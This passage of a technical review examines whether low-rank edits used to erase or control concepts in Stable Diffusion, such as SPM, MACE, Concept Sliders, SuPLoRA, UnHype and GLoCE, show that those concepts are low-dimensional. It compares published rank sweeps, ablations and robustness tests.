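They see no trend and conclude that one dimension is enough for the task. This seems right for Mickey, but a cartoon character with a distinctive name is the kind of concept likely to benefit least from extra directions. The table does not show whether extra directions would help erase "nudity".

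Another weakness of the test is that a wider adapter would score about the same whether or not Mickey occupied further directions. The removal scores in the table vary by about three percentage points, while changing other settings at a fixed rank of 1 had much larger effects. Raising η from 0.5 to 10 in the Snoopy experiment increased the share of images assigned to the empty prompt from 18% to 41%. Switching off both the anchoring and the gate in the Mickey experiment increased it from 13.5% to 79%. The losses and the gate, rather than the number of directions, were therefore limiting the removal.

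### How much of the precision comes from the gate

The gate, which is separate from the rank-1 edit, compares the prompt with the concept's name and weakens the edit when they do not match. *SPEED* (2025), a paper on a competing method, likens this to a text filter. The size of the added matrix depends on the prompt, so the gated model has no single ΔW. Some of the information about which prompts concern Snoopy is in a rule outside the network, so the adapter's directions need not capture it.

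Lyu and colleagues tested the anchoring and the gate separately while erasing Mickey. Every row below is a rank-1 adapter.

| Variant | CLIP score for Mickey | FID, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, dogs | FID, legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.68 | 103.50 | 98.70 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 50.33 | 42.69 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 42.25 | 35.61 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
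| Both | 63.04 | 31.28 | 25.62 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

Anchoring alone halves the damage to Snoopy. Adding the gate lowers the FID by a further 38% for Snoopy and by 61% for legislators.

These figures may overstate the gate's contribution. The gate also raised the score for Mickey, from 53.67 to 63.04, which means that less of the concept was removed. According to its formula, the gate should be fully open for any prompt that contains the word "Mickey", so adding it should not change those images. Part of the gain for other concepts may therefore come from an edit that was weaker for all prompts.

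The retest in *SPEED* doesn't have this problem. With Snoopy erased, his CLIP score was 23.72 with or without the gate, compared with 28.51 for the unedited model. Removing the gate raised the FID from 31.21 to 43.03 for Mickey, from 19.82 to 25.95 for Pikachu and from 30.95 to 42.53 for Hello Kitty. The gate therefore prevented roughly a quarter of the change to these neighbours, and the trained directions and anchoring account for the rest of SPM's precision.

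The gate matters much more when several adapters run at once. With adapters installed to erase ten celebrities, a face detector recognised other celebrities in 52% of the images generated of them with the gate on and 5% with it off, compared with 90% for the unedited model.

However, a rank-1 edit can be precise without a gate. In the same Snoopy test, UCE's ungated rank-1 edit lowered the target's score to 23.19, slightly further than SPM did, and changed all four neighbouring characters less.

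### MACE's two stages

MACE first addresses the traces of the target concept that the text encoder leaves in the embeddings of the prompt's other words. SPM does not treat these traces separately. Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. In CLIP's encoder, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the traces must lie in the embeddings of the words after "puppy" and of the end marker.

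The first stage removes these traces with a closed-form edit. For each word that occurs alongside the target concept, let e_f be its embedding in a prompt that mentions, for example, an airplane, and e_g its embedding when a generic word such as "sky" replaces "airplane". MACE minimises UCE's objective to bring the edited projection's output for each e_f close to We_g, the original projection's output for e_g. A weight λ applies to the embeddings e_p to preserve. The edit changes the keys and values of the words around "airplane" but not those of "airplane" itself.

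The second stage trains a LoRA to reduce attention to the target word. Lu and colleagues generate eight images of the concept with the original model and use a segmentation tool to mark the region the object occupies. They then add noise to the images, pass them through the refined model, and record how strongly each position in the image attends to the target's tokens. The loss is the sum of the squared attention weights inside the marked region. Training runs for 50 steps in most tasks and 120 for explicit content.

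It also concentrates on a band of fairly low noise levels, because the general layout of an image takes shape earlier, at high noise. Portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley start out much alike, so an edit to those early steps could damage the portraits of everyone named Paul.

Lu and colleagues list rank 1 in their hyperparameters for every task: each of the ten object classes, one to 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles and explicit content. They cite the hypothesis of Hu and colleagues that weight changes have a low intrinsic rank, but did not choose rank 1 by comparing ranks. Their ablations vary the stages of the method and the choice of projections. Other settings changed with the task. Across the ten object classes, for example, the weight λ on preservation ranged from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships.

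For the object test, Lu and colleagues erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of image categories, one at a time. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each class in the generated images, averaged over the ten erasures.

| Model | Erased class | Its synonyms | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| UCE | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |

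MACE's largest advantage over UCE is on synonyms, and it comes mainly from a few classes. After UCE erased "truck", CLIP still recognised a truck in half of the images generated for "lorry", "rig" and "hauler", compared with 9% after MACE. For cats, UCE did slightly better than MACE on synonyms and about as well overall. MACE's stages plausibly explain its lead, since UCE edits only the name, but the two methods also use different destinations and preservation terms.

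To erase explicit content, Lu and colleagues targeted four words ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and generated images from the I2P prompts. The detector counted 111 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for the original model and 182 for UCE. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 16, but those of male genitalia stayed at 7. Feet made up 39 of the remaining 111. The edit also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.34 to 29.41, the lowest of any method in the comparison.

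MACE's reduction is 85.1%, almost the same as SPM's 85.3%, but the agreement is probably partly luck. Lyu and colleagues counted 1,509 exposed body parts, twice as many as Lu and colleagues did for the same unedited model and prompts, so the two groups must have generated or scored the images differently.

### The rank of MACE's total edit

The rank of 1 in MACE's list of hyperparameters applies only to the LoRA. Before any fusion with the LoRAs of other concepts, the whole change to a projection is

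ΔW = [Σᵢ W(e_g,i − e_f,i) e_f,iᵀ] M⁻¹ + BD

where M = Σᵢ e_f,i e_f,iᵀ + λ Σⱼ e_p,j e_p,jᵀ, and BD is the LoRA. As with UCE, the first part has a rank of at most the number of remapped embeddings, n. The LoRA adds at most 1, so the bound for the total is n + 1.

Take the prompt "an airplane over the city at night". The word "an" comes before the target, so its embedding is the same in both versions and contributes nothing. The five words after "airplane" and the end marker all change, which allows a rank of 6 from this prompt and 7 with the LoRA. Lu and colleagues use GPT-4 to write a variety of prompts for each concept, and every new context can add more. (For object classes they replace the preserved embeddings with a general penalty on changes to W, because COCO captions mention cats and airplanes. The bound is the same.)

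The actual rank could be well below the bound. The embeddings of the remapped words all contain information about the same airplane, so the differences e_g − e_f may point in similar directions, and a few directions might account for most of the change. We could only confirm this from the singular values of the finished matrices. Either way, MACE's good scores on synonyms are not evidence of what a rank-1 edit can do, because MACE did not use the LoRA alone.

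### What later tests found

*Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) observes that early evaluations often relied on a few direct prompts for the target concept and coarse checks of everything else. Newer benchmarks use indirect prompts and test closely related concepts. SPM and MACE both score worse on these benchmarks.

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, had a language model write prompts that imply a concept without naming it, and kept those that made the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce the concept. After SPM erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in that style. SPM's gate may have contributed to this failure because the prompt contains no part of Van Gogh's name, but the painting's title also evokes his style by itself.

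Their score for these prompts measures how similar the edited model's image is to the original image, and is zero if the concept still appears. Higher scores are better.

| Kind of concept | SPM | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.286 | 0.473 | 0.579 |
| Artistic styles | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| Celebrities | 0.749 | 0.589 | 0.579 |

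When prompts named the style, SPM scored 0.968 and MACE 0.949 on a related measure. SPM's result for celebrities was the best of the eleven methods tested, so the weakness depends on the concept. It doesn't seem to depend on low rank in any simple way, since ESD, which trains a model's weights with no cap on the rank of the change, scored only 0.178 on implied styles.

The damage to neighbours also looks worse with harder tests. When Lu and colleagues erased cats, they checked dogs and eight other classes, such as ships, trucks and frogs. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, checked tigers and cheetahs. Across ten erased objects, MACE lowered recognition of visually similar concepts from 85.0% to 66.4%, and CLIP still recognised the erased object in 37.7% of images prompted with its synonyms and paraphrases. UCE kept recognition of similar concepts at 82.7%,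 but CLIP still recognised the erased object in 68.3% of the synonym and paraphrase images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MACE, because Amara and colleagues redirected every erased concept to an empty prompt, whereas MACE is designed to redirect it to a broader category or a generic word.

*SPEED* found a similar imbalance with MACE's default settings. MACE removed more of Snoopy than SPM did, with a CLIP score of 20.90 against 23.72, but its FID for Mickey was 105.97 against SPM's 31.21. *SPEED* also tested MACE's nudity erasure with an attack that uses the model's weights to search for prompts that restore the content. The attack succeeded in 67% of cases.

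By 2026, MACE had become a baseline for newer methods. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which trains LoRAs for a more recent type of image generator, reports lower attack success rates than MACE on every benchmark it used.

### What a rank-1 success proves

Let R(P) be a concept's edit rank for all the prompts in a set P, with the other requirements held fixed. One successful rank-1 edit shows that R(P) is at most 1. Adding harder prompts to P can raise R(P) but cannot lower it, because any edit that works for the larger set also works for the smaller one. A rank-1 edit that succeeds on prompts naming Van Gogh therefore gives an upper bound for those prompts, but not for "starry night".

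The bound also depends on the limit on damage. Gated SPM meets a strict limit but is not a fixed weight edit. If the gate is removed, SPM becomes a fixed weight edit, but the bound of 1 then holds only under a looser limit. For MACE, the demonstrated bound is n + 1.

A failed rank-1 edit is weaker evidence about a concept's dimensionality than a successful one. When the prompt "starry night" brings back Van Gogh's style after an edit, that edit has failed, but another rank-1 edit might have worked. To show that a concept needs more than one direction, a researcher would have to rule out every rank-1 edit, or at least train many of them under the same conditions as higher-rank edits and find that the higher ranks consistently do better.

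## Low-rank training compared with unrestricted training

If a low-rank edit works because the concept itself is low-dimensional, training without a rank limit should not improve the edit, and it may do harm by changing directions unrelated to the concept. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Concept Sliders*, in which Gandikota and colleagues trained low-rank adapters that adjust an attribute by degrees, such as a person's age or the rust on a car. When they retrained an age slider without a rank limit, it did worse than the low-rank version on all three of their measures.

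### How a Concept Slider works

A text-based slider needs a target prompt c_t, such as "person", and a pair of opposites, c₊ ("old person") and c₋ ("young person"). The original model predicts the noise for each of the three. A LoRA then learns to make the edited model's prediction for plain "person" equal

ε(c_t) + η · (ε(c₊) − ε(c₋))

where η is a strength fixed during training. In terms of probabilities, the slider multiplies the chance of each image X by (P(c₊|X) / P(c₋|X))^η, so images that look old become more likely and images that look young become less likely.

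The difference between "old person" and "young person" can contain more than age. The instructions released with the code warn that an age slider trained this way makes all old people male. The remedy is to add preserved attributes p, such as sexes or races, to both prompts:

ε(c_t) + η · Σ_p [ε(c₊, p) − ε(c₋, p)]

One term of the sum might compare "Asian old person" with "Asian young person". Race is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so a shift towards one race tends to cancel, while the shift in age appears in every term.

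Some attributes, such as the exact size of the eyes, are hard to put into a prompt. For these, the slider learns from about half a dozen pairs of pictures, x_A with small eyes and x_B with large ones. Training adds noise ε to both and minimises

‖ε₋(x_A) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_B) − ε‖²

where ε₋ is the prediction with the adapter subtracted from the weights and ε₊ the prediction with it added. Features that both pictures share pull the adapter in opposite directions and largely cancel.

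After training, the user can strengthen, weaken or reverse the edit by changing the LoRA's scale α, which multiplies ΔW. The sampler leaves the LoRA off during the early denoising steps, so the original model determines the image's layout before the edit changes any details.

*Concept Sliders* doesn't state a rank, but the commands Gandikota and colleagues published with their code set it to 4 for both text and image-pair sliders. *CASL* (2026), which uses Concept Sliders as a baseline, describes the original implementation as editing linear and convolutional layers but skipping cross-attention. If so, a slider's edit to each layer responds to four directions in the image features, and the slider doesn't change the key and value projections that UCE and MACE edit.

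### The age ablation

Gandikota and colleagues generated 2,500 images for each version of the age slider. Interference is the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed.

| Version | ΔCLIP (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Interference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| No rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| No preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

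Without the rank limit, the images changed almost four times as much, as measured by LPIPS, but matched the intended age less well. In sample pictures, some of the extra change was in clothing and backgrounds. This is a good reason to use a low rank when building an age slider with this recipe.

It is less clear that the number of directions made the difference, because an edit that is too strong could give the same pattern. A badly distorted face doesn't look much like an old person. In *Text Slider*, Chiu, Fang and Chen (2025) saw abrupt drops in ΔCLIP when they turned their sliders up too far, and the usable range of α for age shrank from 0–0.4 at rank 4 to 0–0.1 at rank 16. Gandikota and colleagues do not report how they trained or scaled the unrestricted version, so it may have been scaled beyond its usable range. A fairer test would reduce its strength until both versions aged people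 equally, then compare how much each damaged the image.

The difference in ΔCLIP is also small relative to how much this measure can vary between tests. Chiu and colleagues tested a Concept Slider for age on SDXL and obtained a ΔCLIP of 2.01, about half the original figure, with a similar LPIPS of 0.05. Different prompts and a different α could easily explain the lower ΔCLIP. The ablation's LPIPS and interference results are therefore stronger evidence than its ΔCLIP result.

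### Did training find a minimal subspace?

Gandikota and colleagues go further than recommending a low rank, since they claim that low-rank training finds the minimal concept subspace. The ablation can't establish a minimum, because it compares one low rank with no limit at all, on one attribute. If the slider had rank 4, ranks 1 to 3 might have done as well or better. (Rank-one adapters outperformed higher ranks at a fixed training budget in *SliderSpace* (2025), a later method for splitting a concept into many sliders.)

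The last row of the table is a more serious problem for the claim. That slider, trained on plain "old person" and "young person" with the rank limit still in place, changed race or gender in 36% of the images. The limit was therefore not enough to isolate age, and the adapter learned a low-rank mixture of age, race and gender. Preserved attributes removed most of the interference by changing what the adapter had to learn, without changing how many directions it could use.

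Newer sliders have the same problem. *SliderEdit++* (2026), which controls several attributes at once with LoRAs, reports that suppressing one attribute can shift another. It adds a loss that pushes the sliders' effects on the model's predictions to be orthogonal. Some of the mixing is present even without sliders. *SliderEdit* (2025) found that asking the unmodified image editor for a different skin tone could also change hair colour or lighting. It is not obvious how limiting the rank would undo such links.

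Edits to different parts of a model can also control the same attribute. Chiu and colleagues trained a rank-4 LoRA in the text encoder alone and left the denoising network unchanged. On SDXL, it had a ΔCLIP of 2.90 for age, compared with 2.01 for the Concept Slider, though its LPIPS was higher (0.072 against 0.052). Attribute Control, an earlier method that learns a shift in the text embeddings, had a ΔCLIP of 2.67 and an LPIPS of 0.057. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the order reversed, and the Concept Slider had the highest ΔCLIP of the three. At least three quite different small edits can therefore control age, and these results don't show that any one of them is *the* subspace for it.

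Regularisation could explain why low rank helps, without any assumption about the size of the concept. The training loss constrains the model's predictions only for the prompts and noisy latents used in training. An unrestricted edit has far more freedom than a low-rank one to fit those while changing the model's other predictions. A penalty on the size of ΔW, or fewer training steps, might also limit these unwanted changes. Gandikota and colleagues did not test these alternatives.

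Results from concept erasure suggest that a rank limit is not always enough. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, compared full fine-tuning with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that also rescales each column of the weight matrix. They measured how far each column had turned from its original direction. Both methods could turn the columns a long way, and larger turns went with a greater loss of the original image's structure. This points to the size and direction of the change as the things to control. The comparison isn't a clean test of rank, however. DoRA computes

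W′ = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

column by column, where m holds the new column lengths. Although BA has low rank, rescaling the columns of W₀ can give the total change a high one.

In the eye-size experiment, training few parameters was also not enough to give good control. The Concept Slider enlarged the eyes by 175%, close to the 184% in its training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Custom Diffusion, which fine-tunes cross-attention layers, enlarged them by 97% with an LPIPS of 0.23. Textual inversion, which trains the fewest parameters because it learns only the embedding of a new word, enlarged them by 81% with an LPIPS of 0.21. Custom Diffusion and textual inversion both learned from collections of large-eyed faces and picked up irrelevant features such as blond hair or blue eyes, whereas the slider learned from the contrast within each pair.

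A better test of the subspace claim would use the singular values of the unrestricted edit to check whether most of its change lies in a few directions. If it did, and the same directions appeared in repeated training runs, there would be some reason to think that they belong to the concept. The ablation doesn't report the singular values or compare directions across runs.

As the slider's setting α varies, the weights W₀ + αΔW move along a straight line, whether ΔW has rank 1 or rank 1,000. Every edit, including the unrestricted one, is one-dimensional in this sense, so the slider's single control is not evidence for or against the concept being low-dimensional.

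### Sliders with no weight edit

One can even get a slider without changing the weights. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, observed that the original model can already compute every term of the Concept Sliders objective. Their method runs the first 15 of 50 denoising steps with a neutral prompt. At each remaining step, it asks the model for three predictions, one each for the neutral, positive and negative prompts, and combines them as

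ε(neutral) + η · (ε(positive) − ε(negative))

A Concept Slider learns to approximate this quantity. Computing it directly avoids about 22 minutes of training per concept but increases the time to generate an image series from 6.5 to 9.5 seconds.

Ezra and colleagues tested ten attributes on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 100 image series per attribute and seven settings per series. They also tried shifting the neutral text embedding by a fixed multiple of the difference between the positive and negative embeddings. Range measures how much better the two ends of a series match their respective prompts. Unevenness measures how much the steps between neighbouring settings vary in size.

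| Method | Range (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Unevenness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.062 | 0.276 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| Text-embedding shift | 0.93 | 0.019 | 0.285 |

FreeSliders and Concept Sliders differ in range by much less than the reported spread of about 0.8 for each, so the main advantage of FreeSliders is that it changes the rest of the picture less. Even if the two methods performed equally well, FreeSliders would show that the rank of a weight edit doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept has, because it controls age, smiles and beards with a weight edit of rank zero. A Concept Slider's LoRA is a compressed substitute for a calculation that the original model can perform, and its rank reflects how well that calculation compresses.

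FreeSliders also recomputes the difference between the positive and negative predictions for each picture at each step, so the direction of the edit in prediction space can vary between pictures. The embedding shift, which is fixed for a given setting, achieved only a third of the range. A user can control an attribute with one number even if the model doesn't represent it by one fixed direction.

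Ezra and colleagues also object to ΔCLIP, because a slider can score highly even if it makes its whole change at the first setting or works in only one direction. The age ablation relied on ΔCLIP at a single positive setting, so it doesn't show whether the unrestricted slider changed age gradually or could also change it in the opposite direction.

### Switching a light on and off

Reversing the sign of α exactly reverses the weight change, but it may not reverse the effect on the image. Gandikota and colleagues found roughly symmetrical effects for attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap. Sliders for attributes that are harder to negate, such as wearing no glasses, had a limited negative range.

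Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, met a stronger asymmetry. FLUX.1 Kontext is a model that edits an existing image according to a written instruction. They trained a LoRA on about 320 pairs of interiors, each showing the same room with a lamp on and off. To isolate the adapter's effect, they ran the model on the same input with the adapter at strengths +s and −s and computed

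Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s

where v is the model's prediction. The subtraction cancels the original model's own prediction, along with any effect that is the same at both strengths. A loss term, ‖Δ_on + Δ_off‖², then pushes the adapter's effects in the two tasks to be opposites.

When they used one adapter for both tasks and changed only its sign, it switched lights on about as well as before but switched them off much worse, though they give no figures for this comparison. They therefore trained a separate adapter for switching lights off. Their explanation is that an image of an unlit room contains most of what the model needs to draw the room lit, whereas glare hides shadows, colours and surfaces that the model must reconstruct when it switches the lamp off.

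Switching lights off was harder even with a separate adapter. A multimodal language model classified 7.7% of the edits for switching lights on, and 31.25% of those for switching them off, as merely changing the brightness of the whole picture. The test sets were probably tiny, since these percentages match one image in 13 and five in 16. The failure shows that reversing a direction that adds an attribute well may be a poor way to remove that attribute. It doesn't show that switching a light off needs more directions, because Golenderov and colleagues do not report the rank of their adapters.

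### Why erasure is a harder test than control

An age slider needs only one usable direction, because it succeeds if it makes people look older in some way. It can add wrinkles and grey hair without affecting everything else the model associates with age. The user also helps by choosing a suitable prompt and a strength at which the pictures look good. An edit that erases old age would have to work for "pensioner", "great-grandmother" and "a man born in 1930", and for inputs chosen specifically to defeat it. It would fail if it missed even one route to the concept. Success with a low-rank slider is therefore weaker evidence about a concept's dimension than success with a low-rank eraser would be.

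*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap. The paper erased ten objects and three art styles with several methods, then used textual inversion to search for an embedding that would bring each concept back. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept or, in the last column, the requested unrelated concept.

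| Method | Prompted by name | With the searched embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (trains cross-attention) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u (trains the denoising network) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Gradient ascent (makes images of the concept less likely) | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All four methods appear to succeed when tested with the concept's own name. But the search reverses most of UCE's effect, and the only one of the four that fully resists the search damages unrelated concepts much more.

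Erased concepts can also return without any change to the prompt. When the original model ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the UCE-edited model ran the rest, the classifier still found the concept 62% of the time, compared with 78% for the unedited model. Concept Sliders leave the early steps to the original model to preserve the layout, but doing the same with an erasure edit can let the concept return. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) adds a requirement that doesn't apply to sliders: the concept should stay suppressed after someone fine-tunes the model again.

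The same table allows a rough comparison of low-rank and unrestricted erasure. UCE's edit has rank 1 if it targets only the concept's name, while ESD-x has no rank limit. Yet the search recovered the concept almost as often from ESD-x as from UCE. ESD-u, which is also unrestricted but trains other parts of the network, cut the recovery rate by about half. The choice of layers seems to have mattered more than the rank limit, although UCE also differs from the two ESD variants in its objective.

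## Experiments that vary the rank

Comparing one low rank with no rank limit, as in the age-slider ablation, can't show where extra directions stop helping. A rank sweep, which repeats the same edit at several ranks, can narrow down that point, but research on concept erasure contains few sweeps. Lu and colleagues used rank 1 for every task in MACE without comparing ranks. *TRACE* (2025), which trains erasing LoRAs in the attention layers, sets the rank to about 4 or even 1 to limit interference between concepts.

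Besides the SPM test on Mickey, four papers test a range of ranks. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SuPLoRA, a shared adapter that erases related concepts. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that generates a separate LoRA for each prompt. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun) presents GLoCE, which edits image features without training. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts one LoRA to fit each prompt about a broad concept such as violence. The table gives each method's scores at its lowest and highest rank.

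| Source | Stable Diffusion version | Erased | What the rank limits | Ranks | Erasure score (lower is better) | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.4 | Mickey | Whole edit to a layer | 1, 2, 4, 8 | CLIP score, 63.04 → 62.01 | FID for Snoopy, 31.28 → 32.04 (lower is better) |
| Tu and colleagues | 1.4 | 64 concepts | Frozen input directions of a group's adapter | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Accuracy, 5.78% → 6.66% | CLIP score for parent categories, 25.43 → 26.20 |
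| Wójcik and colleagues | 1.4 | 10 object classes | Edit generated for one prompt | 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 | Accuracy, 6% → 5% | CLIP score on COCO, 30.61 → 30.61 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.4 | 50 celebrities | Destination directions kept | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Accuracy, 1.17% → 1.67% | Accuracy for other celebrities, 93.50% → 95.83% |
| Same | 1.4 | Same | Target directions removed | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | Accuracy, 2.33% → 1.16% | Same measure, 94.50% → 95.33% |
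| Same | 1.4 | Same | Directions the gate reads | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Accuracy, 1.17% → 14.83% | Same measure, 95.17% → 98.83% |
| Gong and colleagues | 1.5 | Violence | Part of the edit that varies with the prompt | 2, 4, 6 | Unsafe images, 8.3% → 5.5% | FID on COCO, 20.9 → 23.2 (lower is better) |

Most of the erasure scores barely change as the rank varies. However, "rank" means something different in almost every row, and only the SPM sweep limits the whole edit in the way needed to infer that concepts are low-dimensional.

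### SuPLoRA and the room outside a parent category

Tu and colleagues noticed that as they erased more celebrities, the model became worse at drawing an ordinary person. They therefore arrange concepts under parent categories, so that "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle" come under "bird", and erase each group with one adapter. The adapter is a LoRA with

ΔW = AB

where B reads the input and A writes the output. (Hu and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) SuPLoRA fixes B before training and trains only A. As in MACE, the training loss reduces the attention that the region containing an object pays to the object's name. A second loss term trains the model to denoise the rest of the image as usual.

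The reason for freezing B is that it controls which inputs the edit can affect. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. One step on A with learning rate λ changes the layer's weights by

−λ G BᵀB

If the rows of B are orthonormal, BᵀB is the projection onto their span, so training can only change how the layer responds to directions in that span. Tu and colleagues embed descriptions of the parent category, find the main directions of these embeddings by singular value decomposition, and choose the rows of B from directions orthogonal to those main directions. If an embedding x of "bird" lies entirely in the span of the parent's main directions, then Bx = 0 and the edit does not change the layer's output for x.

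The test erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four words for nudity, divided into 16 groups. All 30 celebrities had the parent "person", so they shared one adapter. The captured share in the table is the proportion of the orthogonal matrix that the rows of B retain.

| Rank of B | Accuracy on erased concepts | CLIP score for parent categories | Captured share | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.780% | 25.43 | 89.79% | 2.85 MB |
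| 3 | 5.720% | 26.10 | 98.01% | 4.98 MB |
| 5 | 5.830% | 26.21 | 98.53% | 7.11 MB |
| 7 | 6.665% | 26.18 | 98.75% | 9.25 MB |
| 9 | 6.660% | 26.20 | 98.85% | 11.38 MB |

Erasure worked as well at rank 1 as at any higher rank. The small rise after rank 5 is probably noise, because it amounts to about four images out of 480 (eight for each of the 60 celebrities and objects). The parent categories benefited from a higher rank, mostly between ranks 1 and 3.

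The captured share describes directions outside the parent category, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions "macaw" or "Adam Driver" occupies. It also doesn't fully explain the parent scores. Tu and colleagues say that one vector is too few to span the orthogonal directions, but by their derivation a single orthogonal row should be enough to protect the parent. An adapter with a single reading direction may need larger output weights to suppress its targets, so that any remaining overlap with real prompts about people or birds does more damage.

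A comparison of four ways to set up the adapter suggests that the exact choice of directions matters little. An ordinary LoRA, with A and B both trained, scored 25.19 for the parent categories. Freezing a random B raised this to 26.08, and freezing the specially constructed B raised it to 26.21. This is what one would expect in a space of 768 dimensions, where a random direction has on average only 0.65% of its squared length in any given five-dimensional subspace. (The constructed B had a clearer advantage on unerased celebrities, with an accuracy of 83.38% against 81.12%.)

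One reading direction can serve 30 celebrities because, for any 30 linearly independent embeddings c₁, …, c₃₀, there is a vector β with βᵀcᵢ = 1 for all of them. A rank-1 edit αβᵀ can therefore shift all 30 keys by the same vector α, which may be enough to weaken the attention they receive. A higher rank is needed when the required shifts are independent, for example when each celebrity must turn into a different person. SuPLoRA doesn't choose B to satisfy these equations exactly, but it is trained only to reduce attention. The 30 celebrities surely differ in more than one way, but the flat erasure scores don't reflect this.

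### UnHype and a new edit for every prompt

UnHype uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to turn the CLIP embedding c of a prompt into LoRA weights for the cross-attention layers. These weights should redirect the image to something else for an erased concept and be close to zero for any other concept.

Training one LoRA per concept and then teaching the hypernetwork to imitate them would be slow. Wójcik and colleagues instead give the hypernetwork H a second input s, which stands for a step of an imagined training run, and minimise

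‖H(c, s+1) − H(c, s) + η∇L‖²

where L is the erasure loss at the current LoRA weights and η is a learning rate. The hypernetwork thus learns to move its output the way gradient descent would have moved an ordinary LoRA. A separate loss penalises any change in the output for concepts that the model should retain.

The rank limits the edit for each prompt, but not the number of directions the edits can span across prompts. Ten classes can receive ten different rank-1 edits, which together may span ten directions in each matrix, and two prompts about the same class can receive different edits. Success at rank 1 is therefore weaker evidence of low dimension here than it would be for a fixed ΔW.

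The sweep erased all ten classes of Imagenette, a set of easily recognised objects, in one training run. Averaging across the classes hides how much one of them, the tench (a fish), affects the result.

| Rank | Accuracy, all ten classes | Tench | Average of the other nine | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% | 4.9% | 30.61 |
| 3 | 8% | 35% | 5.2% | 30.62 |
| 6 | 5% | 26% | 3.2% | 30.62 |
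| 9 | 4% | 6% | 3.9% | 30.62 |
| 12 | 5% | 22% | 3.4% | 30.61 |

Wójcik and colleagues conclude that performance is stable across ranks and that rank 9 is best. Rank 9 leads only because of its result on the tench. Without the tench, rank 6 would have the lowest accuracy, and ranks 6 to 12 would do slightly better than ranks 1 and 3. The tench scores go up and down with no clear pattern, so chance or unstable training is a more likely cause than the dimensionality of the concept.

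The balance between the two losses mattered about as much as the rank. In a separate test, weighting removal and retention equally left an accuracy of 3%, and weighting removal 20 times as heavily left 5%. The 20-to-1 scores match those for rank 6 in every class, so the rank sweep evidently used that weighting. Equal weighting, tested at one rank, left a lower accuracy than any rank in the sweep.

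The flat CLIP score could also have missed damage to neighbouring concepts at some of the ranks. When Wójcik and colleagues redirected each erased class to an empty prompt instead of a related category, the images for neighbouring concepts matched their prompts less well. For prompts related to the French horn, the raw CLIP similarity fell from 0.247 to 0.210. The researchers note that the CLIP score on COCO captions does not capture this effect.

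Their other experiments used different ranks without comparing them: rank 1 for single objects and for nudity on Stable Diffusion, rank 4 for nudity on the newer model Flux, rank 6 for 100 celebrities, and rank 9 for groups of similar-looking classes. The rank-1 version cut detections of exposed body parts on I2P from 743 to 8. It also altered some harmless pictures, such as nude-coloured lipstick and naked mole rats.

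### The three ranks of GLoCE

GLoCE needs only a few generated images of a target and of some destination concepts. From these it computes the mean and the principal components of the image embeddings in each layer. Lee and colleagues found that a small number of components dominated for many concepts, which is their reason for using low-rank matrices. When GLoCE detects the target, it replaces an image embedding x with Px + b, where

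P = η V_map V_mapᵀ (I − V_tar V_tarᵀ)
b = ημ_map − Pμ_tar

V_tar holds the r₂ main directions of the target, and V_map holds the r₁ main directions of the destination. μ_tar and μ_map are the means of the target and the destination, and η is a strength. The formula removes the target's main directions and keeps only the part of the remainder that lies along the destination's main directions.

The r₂ sweep is the closest of these experiments to a measurement of how many dimensions a person's face occupies. After GLoCE erased 50 celebrities, a face detector still recognised them in 2.33% of images with r₂ = 4, 1.17% with r₂ = 16 and 1.16% with r₂ = 64. The rate levels off after r₂ = 16, which suggests, but does not establish, that a celebrity occupies about 16 dimensions.

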